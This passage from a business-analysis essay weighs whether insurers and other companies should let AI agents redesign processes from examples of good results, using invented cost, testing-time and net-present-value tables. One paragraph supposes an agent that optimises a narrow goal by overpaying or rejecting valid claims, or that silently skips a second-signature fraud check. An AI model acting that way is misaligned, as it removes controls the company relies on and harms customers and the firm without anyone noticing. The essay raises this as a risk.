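In July 2025 Ethan Mollick went further, suggesting that the agent would not have to follow the existing process. His suggestion applies the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's 2019 observation that AI systems that learn for themselves, with enough computing power, had repeatedly beaten systems that relied on human expertise. Aschenbrenner gives the example of AlphaGo, which first imitated expert players of the board game Go and then played millions of games against itself until it was better than any person.

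Most companies' processes developed haphazardly, and nobody has fully written them down. Companies therefore often spend months mapping a process before they automate it. Mollick suggests they could skip this step. An insurer, for example, would show an agent many examples of well-settled claims, and the agent would learn to settle new ones to the same standard by whatever method worked. Years spent refining a process would then give a company less of an advantage, because any rival that could recognise a good result might do equally well.

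*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025), a sceptical essay that discusses Mollick's, compares belief in the lesson to trust in a track record. Much of that record comes from problems like Go, where a program can tell whether it has won and can try again with very few resources.

An insurer learns much more slowly. If an AI agent found a faster way to process claims that raised the rate of serious mistakes from one in 1,000 claims to two, the insurer would have to test the old and new methods on about 23,500 claims each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With 100,000 claims a year, that would take nearly six months. Some mistakes would be discovered only later, when a customer sued.

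A good result is also hard to define. An agent designed only to settle claims quickly might overpay, and one designed to keep payments low might reject valid claims. Steps that look pointless can have a purpose. A second signature, for example, may stop an employee from paying a friend. If an agent skipped it, the letters it produced would be the same as before, so the company might not notice the missing check until someone stole money.

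The examples from ordinary companies so far look more like redesign than like Mollick's suggestion. Allianz, for instance, gave each AI agent a set role in a new process for spoiled-food claims. Shenoy, like Mollick, wants companies to judge AI by real results, but also wants them to record how the work happens and redesign it in person with the staff.

Huxiu's account of Anthropic's interviews says one company's chief investment officer found that an AI-written financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions. A company that looked only at the finished document could easily have missed this. Better agents will make fewer such mistakes and may need fewer examples, but people will still have to decide what they want the agents to achieve.

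### Delays that AI can and cannot shorten

AI already speeds up the technical part of a redesign. Huxiu describes a former airport operations manager who used AI to build vehicle-tracking software, and a chemical plant quality inspector with no programming experience who built a monitoring program. AI Founders reports that a team rebuilt an old application that would have cost $250,000 to replace.

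Moving data is getting easier too. The speaker in *Keep it beautiful* (2026), a talk on AI and software, says that AI can now connect customer records to a company database in ten minutes, a task at which large corporate teams have failed. That is only one person's estimate, and the connection may still break later. Huxiu reports that the operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI but gave up after working out the cost.

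An invented timetable for the insurer's redesign shows how much time such help might save.

| Stage | Months today | Months with better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Document the present process | 4 | 0.5 |
| Write software and move records | 8 | 1 |
| Agree who may settle which claims | 4 | 4 |
| Settle legal liability and satisfy the regulator | 4 | 4 |
| Try the process on real claims and win people's trust | 4 | 4 |
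| Total | 24 | 13.5 |

The first two stages become eight times as fast, but the whole redesign still takes a little over half as long as before. The other stages are slow for reasons that have little to do with computing. Managers who stand to lose their sign-off will resist however good the software is. If an agent wrongly rejects a claim, the insurer has to answer for it, so the directors will want to know who checked the decision. The regulator may have its own timetable, and some customers will keep telephoning out of habit.

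AI could also help a little with these stages. The insurer could run its agents on last year's claims in a few days and show the results to doubtful managers, although this could not test how fraudsters would react to the new process. Regulation and sceptical customers rarely came up in Anthropic's interviews, perhaps because they matter less than people expect, or because few of the companies had gone far enough to encounter them.

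AI Founders argues that a better model only lengthens the queue for checking, because it produces more. Whether it does depends on how much of the output is checked. Suppose an insurer's agents write 1,000 letters a day and each letter takes five minutes to check. Checking them all takes 83 hours a day, or 167 if the agents double their output. But if the agents become so reliable that the insurer needs to check only one letter in 20, checking takes about eight hours a day even at the doubled output. More reliable AI could therefore remove the bottleneck, provided that someone has the authority to reduce the checking.

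### Faster copying by rivals

If AI makes redesign quicker for one insurer, it will do the same for the others. A guest on a podcast by Delphina, which builds AI agents for data science, argues that speed no longer protects a software company from competition because AI can now build a customer database from one prompt in a few minutes. He thinks finishing a product with unusual care still offers protection.

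A rival that can build software cheaply can make more attempts at copying a complicated process, which weakens one of the main protections for a redesign. But the rival would have to copy the organisation as well as the software. The homemade tools in Anthropic's interviews replaced software that companies could already buy, so they mainly threaten software suppliers and are not evidence that a competitor can reproduce a redesigned claims department within months.

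Even if rivals do copy faster, the lower cost of redesign partly makes up for it. In the earlier comparison, a redesign cost the insurer $8 million a year for two years and then earned $15 million a year until rivals caught up. The table compares that redesign with one that AI has made cheaper and quicker, which costs $4 million in a single year. In both cases, the redesign is certain to work and the cost of capital is 10 per cent.

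| Years of extra profit | Value today of the original redesign | Value today of the cheaper redesign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$2.6 million | $8.8 million |
| 2 | $7.6 million | $20.0 million |
| 3 | $16.9 million | $30.3 million |
| 4 | $25.4 million | $39.6 million |

If AI shortens the lead from four years to one, the redesign's value falls by about two-thirds, from $25.4 million to $8.8 million, even though the redesign costs less. If the lead shrinks only to three years, the insurer is better off than before. Rivals would also match simple cost-cutting sooner. The insurer's cost-cutting plan was worth $24.9 million when its savings lasted three years. If they lasted one year, it would be worth $9.1 million, about the same as the redesign, so faster imitation alone is not a reason to prefer quick savings.

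### What waiting is worth

A company may have good reason to delay a redesign if better AI is coming. *Is your AI strategy built for a world that no longer exists?* (2026), an article from the Swiss business school IMD, warns that AI can make a multi-year plan obsolete before the company finishes it. Its author, Mark Seall, runs a company that sells AI services. Like Webster and Westerman, he still recommends starting with small projects, each aimed at one expensive problem.

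Suppose a redesign started now would bring the insurer $5 million a year for five years, until rivals catch up. It would cost $10 million: $6 million for software built around this year's model, and $4 million to train staff and agree who may settle claims. By next year, better coding tools will cut the software's cost to $3 million, but the rest will cost the same. Waiting a year would therefore save the insurer $3 million but lose it the first year's $5 million. If it starts now, next year's model may make its software obsolete, and replacing it would cost $3 million.

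| Value today, in $ million, at a 10% cost of capital | Software lasts | Software becomes obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign everything now | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| Wait a year, with no loss of skill | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Wait a year, then gain a tenth less each year for lack of practice | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Train staff and change authority now, build the software next year | 8.6 | 8.6 |

If the insurer would learn nothing by starting now, it should wait if the software has more than a one-in-three chance of becoming obsolete. But if lack of practice would reduce its later gains by even a tenth, it should start now unless that chance is above about 86 per cent.

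The last row assumes that the insurer saves $1 million in the first year by letting clerks settle small claims without a manager's signature. This option is better than waiting, and better than redesigning everything now if the chance of obsolescence is above about 13 per cent. It works because the insurer delays only the spending that will get cheaper.

The case for waiting also weakens with time. If the price of the software halved again the following year, waiting for that second cut would leave the redesign worth only $5.7 million, because the insurer would have given up two of its five years of gains. Waiting makes most sense when the redesign is mainly software for a particular model and brings in little each year, and least sense when most of the cost is in training people and changing who makes decisions, or when the company can learn only by trying.
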